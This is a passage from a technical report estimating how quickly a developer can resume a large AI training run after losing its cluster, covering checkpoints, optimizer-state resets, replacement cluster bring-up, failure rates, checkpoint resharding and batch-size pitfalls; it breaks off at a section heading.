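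In May 2024, Google Cloud accidentally deleted the private cloud that ran many of the Australian pension fund UniSuper's systems, because an operator had left a setting blank a year earlier. Members couldn't log in for about a week, and some services took longer to return. UniSuper had backups with another provider, and backups in a separate Google storage service also survived. Google and UniSuper both worked on the recovery. A developer in a dispute with its provider couldn't expect that much help, though its checkpoint would be simpler to restore than a pension fund's connected systems.

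Customers in these cases were without service for about one to five weeks. In most cases the data was available or could be restored, and the length of the interruption depended largely on whether the provider cooperated and whether the customer had other infrastructure to move to. The cases are too few, and too different from a training run, to give a typical recovery time.

### Resuming from an old checkpoint

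A developer with a complete off-site copy has to repeat only the work done since it was saved. The reference run processes about 576 billion tokens a day, so the developer would have to reprocess that many if the copy is one day old, or about 5.8 trillion if it is ten days old.

The table gives the training time still needed on a new cluster of the same speed, excluding the time to find and prepare that cluster. The figure for weights without optimizer state is an estimate, explained below.

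| What survives | Restart from | Training left | Work to repeat | Rent for repeated work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage still open | Day 50 | 37 days | A few minutes | Negligible |
| Complete copy, one day old | Day 49 | 38 days | 20,000 accelerator-days | $1 million |
| Complete copy, ten days old | Day 40 | 47 days | 200,000 accelerator-days | $9.6 million |
| Weights only, from day 50 | Day 50, with a fresh optimizer | 37 to 38 days | Up to about a day's worth | Up to about $1 million |
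| Nothing | Day 0 | 87 days | 1 million accelerator-days | $48 million |

If the developer copies its checkpoints at regular intervals and the cutoff comes at a random moment, it loses half an interval of training on average. With a copy every ten days, that is five days on average and ten in the worst case. If the cutoff interrupts a transfer, the newest copy might be incomplete, and the developer would have to use the one before.

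Repeating the lost days of training may go slightly faster than the first time. If the engineers kept their logs elsewhere, they know which batches of data caused trouble and can skip them. They still have to repeat most of the work, because the model must process the same amount of text to learn what it had learned by day 50.

### Resuming from weights alone

Sometimes a developer has recent weights but no recent checkpoint. Teams often export the 2-byte working copy of the weights to test a model or run it for users, and may do so with another provider. The export lacks the precise copy of each weight, the optimizer's two averages and the position in the training data.

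The data position is the easiest to replace. If the developer knows how many updates the model has had and how large each global batch was, it can work out how much text the run has used. If the precise copy of the weights is lost, the developer has to continue from rounded weights. In the usual 2-byte format for training, rounding changes each weight by at most about 0.4%. Developers routinely run finished models at this precision with little loss of quality, so it probably does little harm here too.

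The missing averages cause more trouble at first. With Adam, the optimizer described earlier, each update changes a weight by roughly

learning rate × average correction / √(average squared correction).

The learning rate is a number engineers set to control the size of each step. The first average smooths out differences between batches, so corrections pointing in opposite directions mostly cancel. The second average adjusts for how large each weight's corrections usually are.

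At its first step, a fresh optimizer has seen only one batch, so the average correction is that batch's correction, and the square root of the average square is its absolute size. Dividing one by the other gives plus or minus 1, so every weight moves by the full learning rate, in a direction that may be mostly noise. In an established run with a common setting, where each new batch contributes a tenth of the first average, pure noise would move a weight by about √(0.1/1.9), or 0.23, of the learning rate. The first step after a reset can therefore be more than four times too large, for trillions of weights at once. This helps explain the large spikes that *LLMTailor* warns of when a run resumes without the averages.

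The usual remedy is a warm-up, in which engineers start with a learning rate near zero and raise it gradually, so the weights hardly move while the optimizer rebuilds its averages. With the settings DeepSeek published for DeepSeek-V3, each update cuts the contribution of older information to the second average by 5%, so only about 0.6% of the original contents remains after 100 updates. A fresh optimizer can therefore rebuild most of what it needs within a few hundred updates.

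The time this takes depends on the global batch. If the reference run used 67 million tokens per update, the largest batch in the Allen Institute's tests, each update would take about ten seconds and 100 updates would take 17 minutes. Developers usually warm up for longer when they start a new model. DeepSeek-V3's developers took 2,000 updates and those of Meta's largest Llama 3 model took 8,000. At ten seconds each, that would be between 5.6 and 22 hours. The model still learns something during this time, so the loss should be less than a day. (A smaller batch would make each update, and so the warm-up, shorter.)

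Experiments on much smaller models broadly support this. In 2023, Vladislav Lialin and colleagues published ReLoRA, a training method that deliberately clears most of the optimizer state at intervals. They found that training could become unstable after a reset, and prevented this by warming up the learning rate over 50 to 100 updates each time. Their largest model had 1.3 billion weights.

Kshitij Gupta and colleagues (2023) continued training a finished model with 410 million weights. When they raised the learning rate again, the model's error rose at first, even on the kind of text it had already trained on, and then fell. Their experiment probably overstates the problem for an interrupted run, because they had already lowered the learning rate almost to its minimum, as developers do at the end of training, and then raised it far above that level. A developer resuming on day 50 only needs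 to return to the learning rate it was using when the run stopped.

Larger models have also continued training from published weights. Kazuki Fujii and colleagues (2024) took Meta's Llama 2 models, the biggest of which has 70 billion weights, and trained them on about 100 billion more tokens to improve their Japanese. Meta had released the weights without the optimizer state, and the models still improved a great deal. Training can therefore continue from the weights alone, but the researchers had no uninterrupted run to compare with, so they couldn't measure how much progress they lost by starting without the optimizer state.

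No public measurements seem to exist for a model near the size of the reference run, so the estimate of up to a day is an inference from how quickly the averages refill and how long developers normally warm up. If the estimate is about right, recent weights are more useful than a complete but older checkpoint. A developer with weights from day 50 and a full checkpoint from day 40 should probably try the weights first. If the error doesn't return to its previous level within a day or so, the developer can still go back to the checkpoint, having lost only the time spent trying.

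An export in a smaller format is less useful. Companies often compress each weight to 1 byte or half a byte to run a model more cheaply, which rounds the weights much more coarsely. Training could still continue from such a copy, but the model would first have to recover what the compression removed, and it is unclear how long that would take at this scale.

### Starting again

Without a usable copy of the weights, the reference run needs its full 87 days again, and the developer may also have lost the training data. Companies that licensed data to the developer can send it again, and web archives are public. But if the developer kept no copy of the processed text, filtering and preparing 50 trillion tokens again could delay the restart considerably.

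A second attempt might take less time than the first because the engineers have already settled the model's design, the mixture of data and the learning rate, and have found many of the bugs in their software. According to Meta's 2022 account of training OPT-175B, the team had to lower the learning rate and go back to an earlier checkpoint when training became unstable. A second run could have used the better settings from the start. But hardware failures also caused at least 35 manual restarts over two months, and knowing about those in advance wouldn't have prevented them.

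Starting over also lets the developer use any improvement found since the first run began, including changes to the model's architecture, which a resumed run has to keep. If better methods reached the same quality with 20% less computation, the second attempt would take about 69 days. If the new cluster were also twice as fast, it would take about 35 days, slightly less than the 37 that remained on the old cluster at the cutoff. These figures are illustrative, and the developer would have to test any new methods before relying on them.

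For the same reason, a very early checkpoint may not be worth using. On a cluster of the original speed, a run resumed from day 10 needs 77 more days, while a new run with the 20% saving needs 69. Resuming therefore saves time only if the checkpoint dates from after about day 17. A developer that was unhappy with the original design might prefer to start over even if it had a later checkpoint.

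## How long does it take to get a replacement cluster working?

Whether the developer resumes from a checkpoint or starts over, it needs a new cluster. The reference run used 20,000 accelerators in one place. In 2026, the wait for that many could be under a month if a finished cluster was available, or about five months if the developer had to queue for a new one. Testing and repairing a newly built cluster until it is usable, known as bring-up, probably adds several weeks.

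### From contract to full-scale trial

The developer and the provider agree on a contract. The provider then allocates machines it already runs or takes delivery of new ones. Engineers configure the network and storage and test each machine, and technicians repair the ones that fail. Finally, the developer tests its training program on the whole cluster.

Many of these steps can overlap. The developer can copy its checkpoint while lawyers are still negotiating. New machines arrive in racks (cabinets that each hold many accelerators), and engineers can test the first racks before the last arrive. They can also run training jobs on healthy machines while technicians repair others. The full-scale trial has to come last because it needs the whole cluster working at once.

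A cluster that another customer has just left should need much less work, because its previous users have already found most of the loose cables and weak machines.

### The wait for machines

According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, a market report from spring 2026, AI labs usually rent clusters of 24,000 to 48,000 GPUs or more on contracts of four to five years. The reference cluster is only slightly smaller, so a developer that needs 37 more days of computing might have to commit to four years. At the $2 per accelerator-hour assumed earlier, 37 days would cost about $36 million and four years about $1.4 billion. A large developer will have other uses for the machines, but it still has to negotiate a billion-dollar contract quickly.

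That spring, short-term rentals were sold out for every type of GPU. Half the providers SemiAnalysis asked could not supply even 64 of Nvidia's older Hopper GPUs. New clusters of the later Blackwell GPUs were due for delivery in June or July, and customers had already booked everything coming online before August or September. A developer that lost its machines at the end of March would have waited about five months for unreserved capacity, which is longer than the entire reference run.

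Existing customers could get capacity sooner. In April 2026, Anthropic announced an agreement with Amazon for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity, with "meaningful compute" arriving within three months and nearly 1 gigawatt by the end of the year. Anthropic had worked with Amazon since 2023, already used more than a million of its Trainium2 chips, and committed to spend more than $100 billion over ten years. Some of the new capacity was due to come online that quarter anyway. Amazon promised this schedule to a favored customer during a shortage, and a newcomer might have waited longer. The three months was also a planned delivery time rather than a measured one, and Anthropic didn't define "meaningful".

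A much faster case followed in May, when Anthropic agreed to take over all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, 11 times as many as the reference run needs. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic would get this capacity within the month. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centers, assumes from the announcement that Anthropic was using the site by June 1, but has no confirmation. SpaceX could offer the machines so quickly because they were already installed and its own AI lab, xAI, had a second site to run on. A developer that loses its cluster on day 50 can't count on finding such an opening. The month also excludes the time the two companies spent negotiating before they signed.

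By late November, there was a sudden oversupply of chips, according to The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*. Only weeks earlier, The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* had described companies struggling to find enough capacity. Rents on multi-year contracts for some of the most advanced chips fell by 30% to 40% within weeks, according to 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting on the oversupply. One cause was a new US export control order that left more chips on the American market. Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) noted that Anthropic was handing back chips, and brokers quoted in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* described startups quietly doing something similar. A developer's wait for replacement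 machines could therefore depend heavily on the month in which it loses its own.

It is less clear that the oversupply shortens the wait for 20,000 connected accelerators. SpaceX cut its rent for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 per GPU-hour to between $10 and $12, and Elon Musk confirmed the cut but said that prices for large training clusters were still rising. Musk has an interest in saying so, since SpaceX rents out such clusters, and the fall in multi-year rents suggests that larger ones may be getting easier to find too. But a few hundred spare GPUs at each of several startups wouldn't help the reference run. (Those small-cluster prices are also five to six times the rent assumed here.)

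A developer that signs up for an unfinished data center also risks construction delays. SemiAnalysis has reported serious delays, including one at Core Scientific, which builds data centers for CoreWeave. However, it disputes a widely repeated claim that half of the US data center capacity planned for 2026 would be late or canceled.

### Bring-up

Imbue's *From bare metal to a 70B model* (2024) is still the most detailed public account of getting a new cluster working. Imbue, an AI developer, set up 511 machines, each with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. About 10% of the machines didn't start, mostly because of physical faults such as miswired cables and broken power supplies. Around a quarter later needed their internal cables reseated, probably because earlier maintenance had jostled the cables.

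The network had worse problems. Someone had designed its top level incorrectly, so the 320 switches formed eight unconnected networks, and crews had to rewire it. Then almost every switch port overheated because hot air flowed back through gaps in the racks. Many links failed only when they carried traffic. Once about a tenth of the network had problems, its software could no longer route data around them reliably. Imbue eventually wrote a program that sent as much data as possible through every port at once, then disabled or repaired the ports that had failed by the end of the day.

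Imbue doesn't say how long this work took on its own, but the whole project, including training the model, took "a few months". A cluster of 20,000 accelerators would have 2,500 machines of the same kind. At Imbue's rates, 250 of them wouldn't start and about 625 would need their cables reseated. If each machine took two hours to reseat, a team of 20 technicians working eight-hour days would need about eight days to do just the cables.

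Bring-up can be much faster. When xAI first built Colossus in 2024, with 100,000 GPUs, training began 19 days after the first rack arrived, according to an Nvidia announcement carried by IT-Online. Building the whole facility took 122 days. The 19-day figure is probably close to a best case, since it comes from company publicity and training may have started on only part of the cluster.

The Allen Institute also had to test and repair both clusters it used for its OLMo 2 models. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), its engineers found badly seated cables and an incorrect ordering of machines in the software that handles communication between GPUs. They needed close help from the hardware vendors, and a developer moving to an unfamiliar provider would have to arrange similar help.

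Blackwell systems were harder to bring up at first. The largest version connects 72 Nvidia GPUs in a rack through shared copper connections, so a fault there can affect many GPUs at once. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, August 2025) reported that nobody had yet completed a large training run on these racks. The copper connections were unreliable even after extensive testing, and operators lacked good tools for finding faults.

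Developers have since overcome this. The Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training a model with 501 billion weights on 6,144 GPUs in the newer GB300 version of these racks. Every new or repaired machine first had to pass a test of 2 to 2.5 hours that stressed its processors and interconnect, and engineers tested whole racks as well. Engineers can test many machines at once, so a first round needn't take more than a day or so. Diagnosing and repairing failures, then retesting, takes longer. Some faults are also slow to appear. Imbue's check for stalled communication between machines could take 12 to 24 hours to find a problem.

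There seems to be no comparable public account for Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. Both companies install their own chips, so most of the bring-up presumably happens before a customer gets access, as part of the wait for delivery.

A reasonable guess from these accounts is that a replacement cluster takes a few days to get working if another customer was using it successfully, and three weeks to three months if it is new. The three weeks is Colossus's 19 days, rounded up, and the three months is a rough reading of Imbue's "few months".

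### Why tested machines can fail as a cluster

Small risks add up across thousands of machines. If each of 2,500 machines has a 99.9% chance of getting through a trial without a fault, the chance that all of them do is

0.999²⁵⁰⁰ = 0.08, or 8%.

A machine can also pass every test and still be slow. *Guard* (Liu, Patni and colleagues, 2026) describes such "grey nodes" in Amazon's training clusters. Standard tests mainly check that the hardware gives correct results, and they are often too short to show how it performs under weeks of heavy load. In one example, a GPU that warmed from 50°C to 77°C lowered its clock speed from 1.93 to 1.38 gigahertz to prevent heat damage, and a single GPU slowed like this can hold up all the others.

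Some faults go unnoticed because the software works around them. When one GPU's network adapter failed, the communication software sent that GPU's data through another GPU's adapter without raising an alarm. Liu and colleagues found that each training step then took 8.7 seconds instead of 8.4. That slowdown would add about 1.3 days to the reference run's remaining 37 days. Poor settings for the CPUs that feed data to the GPUs could reduce speed by up to 15%, which would add up to 6.5 days.

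Other problems arise in equipment that all the machines share. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 63 machines with 504 Blackwell GPUs, where a Korean developer was training a model with 102 billion weights. The storage system showed no problems in tests on two to four machines, but it became a bottleneck when about 60 used it together. Five organizations had to pool their monitoring data to find the cause. Moving from 16 machines to 60 also reduced training speed from 5,500 to 4,267 tokens a second, presumably per GPU, until engineers changed how they divided the work. One startup took more than eight hours because the machines were competing for access to the data files.

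A small trial finds many mistakes without tying up the whole cluster, but it can't reveal a storage system that fails only at full load. Before the Beam run, the Reflection Team tried its final software at reduced scale and compared speed, memory use and the model's error with what it expected.

### How often a large cluster breaks down

Machines keep failing after bring-up. *TrainMover* (Lao, Gao et al., 2024) cites an average of 2.7 hours between failures for Meta's Llama 3 run on 16,000 GPUs. Lablup cites 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days for the same run, or one every 3.1 hours, so the 2.7-hour figure may also include planned interruptions.

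If every GPU is equally likely to fail and failures are independent, doubling the number of GPUs halves the time between failures:

interval = 2.7 hours × 16,000 / number of GPUs.

For 20,000 accelerators, this gives one failure every 2.2 hours, or about 11 a day. For 100,000, it gives one every 26 minutes, close to the 30 minutes in another estimate that Lablup cites for a cluster of that size. Imbue's rule of thumb is that about 3% of machines break each week when the hardware is new. In a cluster of 2,500 machines, that would be 75 a week, which is also one every 2.2 hours.

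The table applies the same scaling to other clusters. The intervals in the last three rows are calculated from reported counts of failures and days. *SAKURAONE* (2026) is a paper about a Japanese cluster of 800 GPUs.

| Run or cluster | GPUs | Time between failures | Scaled to 20,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 16,000 | 2.7 hours | 2.2 hours |
| Another Meta job | 1,024 | 7.9 hours | 24 minutes |
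| Beam | 6,144 | 4.7 hours | 1.4 hours |
| Lablup | 504 | 78 hours | 2.0 hours |
| *SAKURAONE*, first month | 800 | 57 hours | 2.3 hours |

Four of the five scaled figures fall between 1.4 and 2.3 hours. This agreement is partly luck, because the Beam figure counts every time the job had to recover, while those for Lablup and *SAKURAONE* count faults in the cluster, some of which may not have stopped a job. The smaller Meta job shows how much a particular cluster can differ from this pattern. The Reflection Team likewise found that the frequency of interruptions depended more on the cluster than on the team's own training software.

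New clusters tend to break down more often than older ones. The *SAKURAONE* cluster had 13 faults in its first month of full operation, 5 in the second and 3 in the third. A few bad machines can cause much of the trouble. At Lablup, 3 of the 63 machines accounted for more than half of the times operators left a machine out of a job. Finding and removing such machines helps a lot, but a developer in a hurry would be training during the first month, when faults tend to be most frequent.

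The developer should judge the full-scale trial by how quickly the run recovers from each failure, because with an average of 11 failures a day, the chance of a day without any is about 1 in 60,000. The Beam run typically took 9.7 minutes to resume after a failure, and about another 50 to get back to 95% of its normal speed. On a cluster that failed every 2.2 hours, a run with the same recovery times would spend nearly half its time below normal speed.

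Reflection kept improving its system while it trained. Over the 21.9-day run, the cluster spent 77% of the time on work that counted toward the final model. That share rose to 92% in the last fifth of the run, after engineers relaunched it with a set of fixes. A developer can therefore start before everything works perfectly, if it accepts slow progress in the first few weeks.

It should also rent more accelerators than it plans to use. Lao and colleagues report that Alibaba keeps about 6% of its GPUs in reserve, which would mean 1,200 spares for the reference run. Reflection trained on 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack and ran less important jobs on the other eight until it needed them. At that ratio, the reference run would need 22,500 accelerators in total.

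### Waiting for a full cluster or starting on part of one

Suppose half the replacement cluster is ready now and the other half will be ready in 30 days. If the developer waits, it makes no progress for 30 days. If it starts on the half it has, it completes 15 days' worth of training in that time and has 22 days left on the full cluster instead of 37. More generally,

days saved = share of the cluster available × days of waiting − days lost in the second move.

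Starting early is therefore worthwhile unless the available share is very small or the wait is very short. With a quarter of the cluster and a ten-day wait, the developer would save at most 2.5 days, and stopping to expand the run could use up most of that.

The choice is harder if the developer can't add machines later, for example because the smaller cluster is at another site and the developer can't afford both clusters. Finishing on half the accelerators would take 74 days, so waiting for the full cluster is faster only if it will be ready within 37 days. With a quarter of the accelerators, waiting is faster if the full cluster will be ready within 111 days.

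These figures assume that half the accelerators do half the work, which may be optimistic. Lao and colleagues point out that spreading the work over fewer machines can slow it down or exhaust the GPUs' memory. Memory can run out because many systems divide the optimizer state among all the accelerators, so with half as many, each has to hold twice as much of it. But a run can clearly be resized. Reflection resized the part of its cluster that updated the model during reinforcement learning, using five different configurations without losing any saved state.

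Training can also interfere with repairs. Imbue ran jobs on 100 to 200 of its machines while it was still fixing the network, often by picking machines at random and keeping the ones that worked. But updating the firmware on only half the cluster, or restarting many machines at once, could disrupt the system that managed the whole network. A developer that starts early would do better to use racks that technicians have finished working on, ideally on switches that won't need further work.

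## How is a run resumed on the same kind of chip in a different cluster?

A developer that loses a cluster of Nvidia GPUs will probably look for another cluster of them, because most of its software will run there unchanged, and moving to a different kind of chip takes far more work. It still has to rearrange the checkpoint, which the old accelerators saved in thousands of pieces that match the old parallelism layout, and retune the program, which its engineers tuned for the old network. Rearranging the checkpoint takes minutes, but getting back to full speed probably takes between three and ten days. The run can train at a lower speed for much of that time.

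### How the layout depends on the cluster

The ways of dividing a run load the network differently. With data parallelism, the copies of the model exchange data only once per update, when they average their corrections. Pipeline parallelism passes results on after each group of layers, and expert parallelism sends each token to the accelerators that hold its experts and collects the results. Tensor parallelism splits each large matrix (a grid of weights) inside a layer, so the accelerators sharing that layer must repeatedly combine partial results.

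Tensor parallelism needs the fastest links. *Diving into 3D Parallelism with Heterogeneous Spot Instance GPUs* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes links that carry 600 gigabytes a second between GPUs in the same machine and 50 gigabytes (400 gigabits) a second between machines. The paper's planning software keeps tensor parallelism on the fast links, gives data parallelism whatever capacity remains there, and places pipeline parallelism last.

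ByteDance's 405-billion-weight model combined three of these methods. According to Wan and colleagues, its engineers divided the layers into 16 stages, split each layer across 8 GPUs, and ran 70 copies of the model, which makes

8 × 16 × 70 = 8,960 GPUs.

Each GPU held 1/128 of the model, or about 3.2 billion weights. For the reference run, suppose one copy of the model occupies 80 accelerators. The old cluster of 20,000 accelerators then ran 250 copies.

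### Rearranging the checkpoint

Each accelerator saves only the pieces it holds. If the new layout divides the model differently, the program looks for pieces whose names and sizes don't match the saved ones. *Universal Checkpointing* (Lian, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) explains that the program then usually stops with an error. Engineers have to reshard the checkpoint, which means regrouping the saved numbers to fit the new layout.

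For example, a matrix might have 12 rows of four numbers. Each number takes up 4 bytes, so each row takes up 16. Four machines each saved three rows in a 48-byte file, and six machines now need two rows each. The six machines can find their rows as follows, where byte 0 is the first byte of each file.

| New machine | Rows it needs | Where they are |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | File 1, bytes 0–31 |
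| 2 | 3 and 4 | File 1, bytes 32–47, and file 2, bytes 0–15 |
| 3 | 5 and 6 | File 2, bytes 16–47 |
| 4 | 7 and 8 | File 3, bytes 0–31 |
| 5 | 9 and 10 | File 3, bytes 32–47, and file 4, bytes 0–15 |
| 6 | 11 and 12 | File 4, bytes 16–47 |

Machines 2 and 5 each have to join rows from two files. All six machines use the same process to load their rows of the optimizer's two running averages, which have the same shape as the matrix.

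In real models, some saved pieces can be joined incorrectly without causing an error. Many models stack their Q, K and V matrices into one, for example with eight rows of Q, two of K and two of V. If two accelerators split this matrix, each would hold four rows of Q, one of K and one of V. Joining their saved pieces end to end gives the expected 12 rows, but in the order Q, K, V, Q, K, V. Seven rows are then in the wrong place, and a program that checks only the matrix's shape won't detect the mistake. Lian and colleagues' software therefore needs a rule for each such case.

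### Universal Checkpointing and ByteCheckpoint

Engineers used to write a separate conversion script for each change of layout. ByteDance's longest had 3,193 lines, and Wan and colleagues report that conversion delayed resumed training by 31 minutes on average. Converting directly between every pair of ten layouts, in both directions, would require 10 × 9 = 90 scripts.

Lian and colleagues avoid this by converting every checkpoint into one common format. Their software first extracts the pieces of each named set of weights from the saved files and joins them. If several GPUs saved identical copies, it keeps one, and if each saved a different part, it puts the parts in order. Next it removes any padding, the filler numbers that some layouts add to make pieces equal in size. It then writes three files for each set of weights, one for the precise weights and one for each of the optimizer's two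 averages. Finally, it works out which part of each file every new GPU needs, and loads it.

In tests, converting and loading a checkpoint took 1.14 to 1.37 times as long as loading an ordinary one. Saving took no extra time, because conversion happens only when the layout changes. A developer can therefore convert a checkpoint after a cutoff even if it never planned to move, as long as the software supports the checkpoint's layout.

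ByteCheckpoint, the ByteDance system, skips the intermediate files. With each checkpoint, it saves an index listing each piece's position in the full model and the file and bytes that contain it. When the checkpoint is loaded, each GPU uses the index to work out what it needs, much as in the table above. A coordinating process collects these requests and divides up the reading, so that the GPUs holding 70 copies of the model don't all read the same bytes from storage. The GPUs then pass the pieces to one another over the interconnect, and training starts once all have finished.

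With this system, a 70-billion-weight model saved on 2,400 GPUs loaded onto 4,800 in 62 seconds, not counting the time to restore the data position. Moving from 4,800 GPUs to 2,400 took 54 seconds. Even if the 62 seconds grew in proportion to the number of weights, the reference checkpoint would load in only about half an hour.

Resharding is routine at ByteDance, where Wan and colleagues counted 1,870 reshardings for resumed pretraining in six months, or about ten a day. Engineers resharded after removing faulty machines, gaining or losing GPUs, or changing the training settings. Most of these runs were probably far smaller than a frontier run, since pretraining and later-stage jobs using ByteDance's main software for large language models averaged 301 GPUs. The company has also used the system at much larger scale, but only after fixing problems that hadn't appeared in small trials. At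 8,960 GPUs, for example, the communication software sometimes froze or ran out of GPU memory while the system was planning a save.

Tests suggest that a resharded model continues to learn normally. Lian and colleagues trained a model with 350 million weights for 100 updates, then continued training it under ten other layouts. They report that the error stayed within 0.02 of the original run's, but their table shows gaps of up to 0.08, or about 1%. They attribute the differences to rounding. Some runs already differed by almost 0.04 on the first update after loading, which seems too much for rounding alone, so the data or random numbers may have differed too.

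### Restoring the data position and random numbers

The program also has to continue from the right place in the training data. At ByteDance, each data loader (the part of the program that supplies the text) collects documents in a buffer until it has enough tokens for a full training sequence. If the number of model copies changes, the software has to split or merge these buffers. Otherwise, the run will lose some text or train on it twice. Moving from 2,400 to 4,800 GPUs took 62 seconds without the data position and 401 seconds with it. Moving in the other direction took 116 seconds with the data position included.

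Changing the number of GPUs can change the order of the training text, even if none is lost. *Zephon* (Böther, Wills and colleagues, 2026) trained the same 1-billion-weight model on 8, 16, 32 and 64 GPUs. With a standard data loader, the finished models' scores differed by up to 0.92 points on one set of tests, where a difference of 0.2 is too small to matter. With the researchers' own loader, they differed by 0.06.

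That loader divides the data into a fixed number of streams and assigns them to machines. With 12 streams, four machines would take three each and six machines would take two each, and each update would use the same text in either case. Restoring the data position took 70 seconds after 1,000 updates and 74 seconds after 10,000, so it shouldn't take much longer for a run that stopped on day 50. However, Böther and colleagues measured these times with only eight processes, and restoring the position took almost seven minutes when each process handled 64 streams.

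Training on the text in a different order isn't necessarily worse. It is more important that the run doesn't skip or repeat any text. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule at Meta that each batch must be trained on exactly once. Keeping the original order still makes the move easier to check. If the engineers have the old logs and a checkpoint from an hour before the cutoff, they can replay that hour on the new cluster and compare the errors at each update with those in the logs.

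Random numbers can also make such a comparison fail. Some models use dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and each machine generates its own random numbers for this. If a portion of text moves to another machine, it gets different random numbers there. *ElasWave* (2025) describes a system that moves the state of the random-number generator along with the work. Google's JAX software uses deterministic random numbers by default, which Google's *Stanford’s Marin foundation model* credits with helping an open project called Marin to keep its training reproducible after interruptions. (Many recent language models don't use dropout in pretraining, so this often matters less than the data order.)

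The errors still won't match exactly. A new layout changes the order in which computers add the corrections, and because they round as they add, the total is slightly different. This is usually harmless. The *ElasWave* tests showed no sudden rises in error from this, and in *DynaTrain* (2026), a 13-billion-weight model that changed layout during training stayed close to an uninterrupted run.

Coarser number formats make the differences larger. In tests reported in *CertiSum* (2026), ordinary training in a 4-bit format began to differ from the uninterrupted run at update 41, after the first change of layout, and the two runs' errors later differed by up to 4.2%. Each update used only four sequences of text, which may have exaggerated the effect. Engineers should therefore expect small differences after a move and look for a gap that persists or grows.

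### Keeping the global batch the same

A run can go badly wrong if the global batch changes with the number of accelerators and nobody notices. Suppose the reference run used 8,000 sequences of 8,192 tokens per update, or about 66 million tokens. Each of the 250 copies of the model handled 32 sequences. After the cutoff, the developer finds only 16,000 accelerators, enough for 200 copies. If every copy still handles 32, the global batch falls to 6,400 sequences, or about 52 million tokens.

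By day 50, the run had made about 439,000 updates. Some programs work out their place in the data by multiplying the number of updates by the current batch size. Here that would give 23 trillion tokens instead of the 28.8 trillion the run had processed. The program would repeat 5.8 trillion tokens, which had taken the old cluster ten days. If it also kept the original plan of about 763,000 updates, it would stop at 40 trillion tokens and never reach the last 10 trillion.

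The learning rate would be wrong too. Engineers normally schedule it by the number of updates and lower it toward the end of the run, so it would reach its minimum 10 trillion tokens early. A smaller batch also makes each update noisier, so the planned rate might be too high before then.

Some software adjusts its count of updates when a run resumes with a different number of examples per update. MindSpore's *Resumable Training*, a guide to one of Huawei's training tools, describes a run that has made 1,000 updates with 64 examples each. If it resumes with 128 examples per update, the program resets the count to 500, so that the total stays at 64,000 examples. The engineers should also halve the planned total number of updates, or the program will use the learning rate from the wrong point on the curve.

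Keeping the batch at 8,000 sequences is simpler. Each of the 200 copies would then process 40 sequences before every update instead of 32. An update would take about 12 seconds instead of 10, and the remaining training would take 46 days instead of 37, but the model would learn from the same batches as before.

The sequences don't always divide evenly among the copies. With 210 copies, 20 would have to process 39 sequences each and the other 190 would process 38. If the program gave each copy's result equal weight in the average, sequences in the smaller groups would count slightly more than the others. The *ElasWave* system corrects its averages for this.

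Developers sometimes change the batch size on purpose and continue the run. Marin trained its 8-billion-weight model on 2.7 trillion tokens using Google's TPU v5e chips, then moved it to a group of v4 chips. The team raised the batch size by 50% to make better use of the new hardware and also changed the learning-rate schedule. This is one of the closest public examples of a run that moved between clusters partway through, although Google provided both clusters.

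A bigger batch can look like an improvement, so an engineer who didn't know about the change might not suspect a problem. When Wan and colleagues doubled the number of model copies in one test and increased the batch, the error fell faster per update.

### Getting back to full speed

A resumed run can be correct and still be slow. Engineers usually measure speed as the share of the accelerators' advertised peak that goes into useful arithmetic:

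share of peak = 6 × active weights × tokens per second / (accelerators × peak speed of each).

The reference run processes 6.67 million tokens a second. If each accelerator has a peak speed of 1,000 trillion operations a second, the share is

6 × 200 billion × 6.67 million / (20,000 × 10¹⁵) = 40%.

If the new cluster reached only 30%, the remaining 37 days would become 49, so it would be worth spending several days to find out why.

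One reason could be memory. If a copy of the model is spread over 80 accelerators, each holds 50 gigabytes of weights in 2-byte form and about as much again for the corrections. This total of about 100 gigabytes fits on a 192-gigabyte accelerator but not on an 80-gigabyte one. Each copy would need at least 160 of the smaller accelerators, and the run would spend more time sending data between them.

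The new cluster's fast links may also connect a different number of GPUs. Nvidia's newest racks connect 72 GPUs directly, while many older machines connect only eight. A layout that splits each layer across 16 GPUs would work well in the racks, but on the older machines each group of 16 would span two machines and have to communicate between them over slower links.

On Meta's network, according to Salpekar and colleagues, a message takes 7 times as long to reach another rack in the same zone as to reach a GPU in the same rack, 15 times as long to reach another zone, and 30 times as long to reach another building. Meta therefore keeps each copy of the model within one zone or building and uses the links between buildings only for data parallelism. A developer moving a run from a single building to a cluster spread over several might have to reorganize it in the same way.

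Engineers then adjust the communication software by choosing the route data takes among the GPUs, how much to send at once, and how much of each GPU to set aside for communication. For traffic between copies of the model, Meta settled on a ring, in which each GPU exchanges data with only two others. It sent the data in chunks of 8 megabytes and used 2 of each GPU's 132 processing units for communication. These settings suited Meta's network and message sizes, and another cluster might need different ones.

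Software can suggest a layout quickly. Wang and colleagues' planner took at most 159 seconds for simulated clusters of up to 64 GPUs, plus 12 to 15 minutes to measure the hardware. But small tests are an unreliable guide to a cluster of 20,000 GPUs. Wan and colleagues say that ByteDance's engineers often have to try out settings at the start of a large run because conclusions from small tests and simulations don't always hold at full scale. Lao and colleagues also say that changing a tuned layout is risky, since memory use, computation and communication affect one another.

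The developer can do some of this work while it waits for the cluster. Before its GPUs were available, Meta built a tool that imitates a very large run on ordinary processors. It showed that one step, in which the copies agree on which of them are working, would take nine seconds with 100,000 GPUs. Engineers cut this to 0.7 seconds, and the real cluster later matched that figure. The tool can't find problems in the code that runs on the GPUs.

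### Why recovery within a cluster is so much faster

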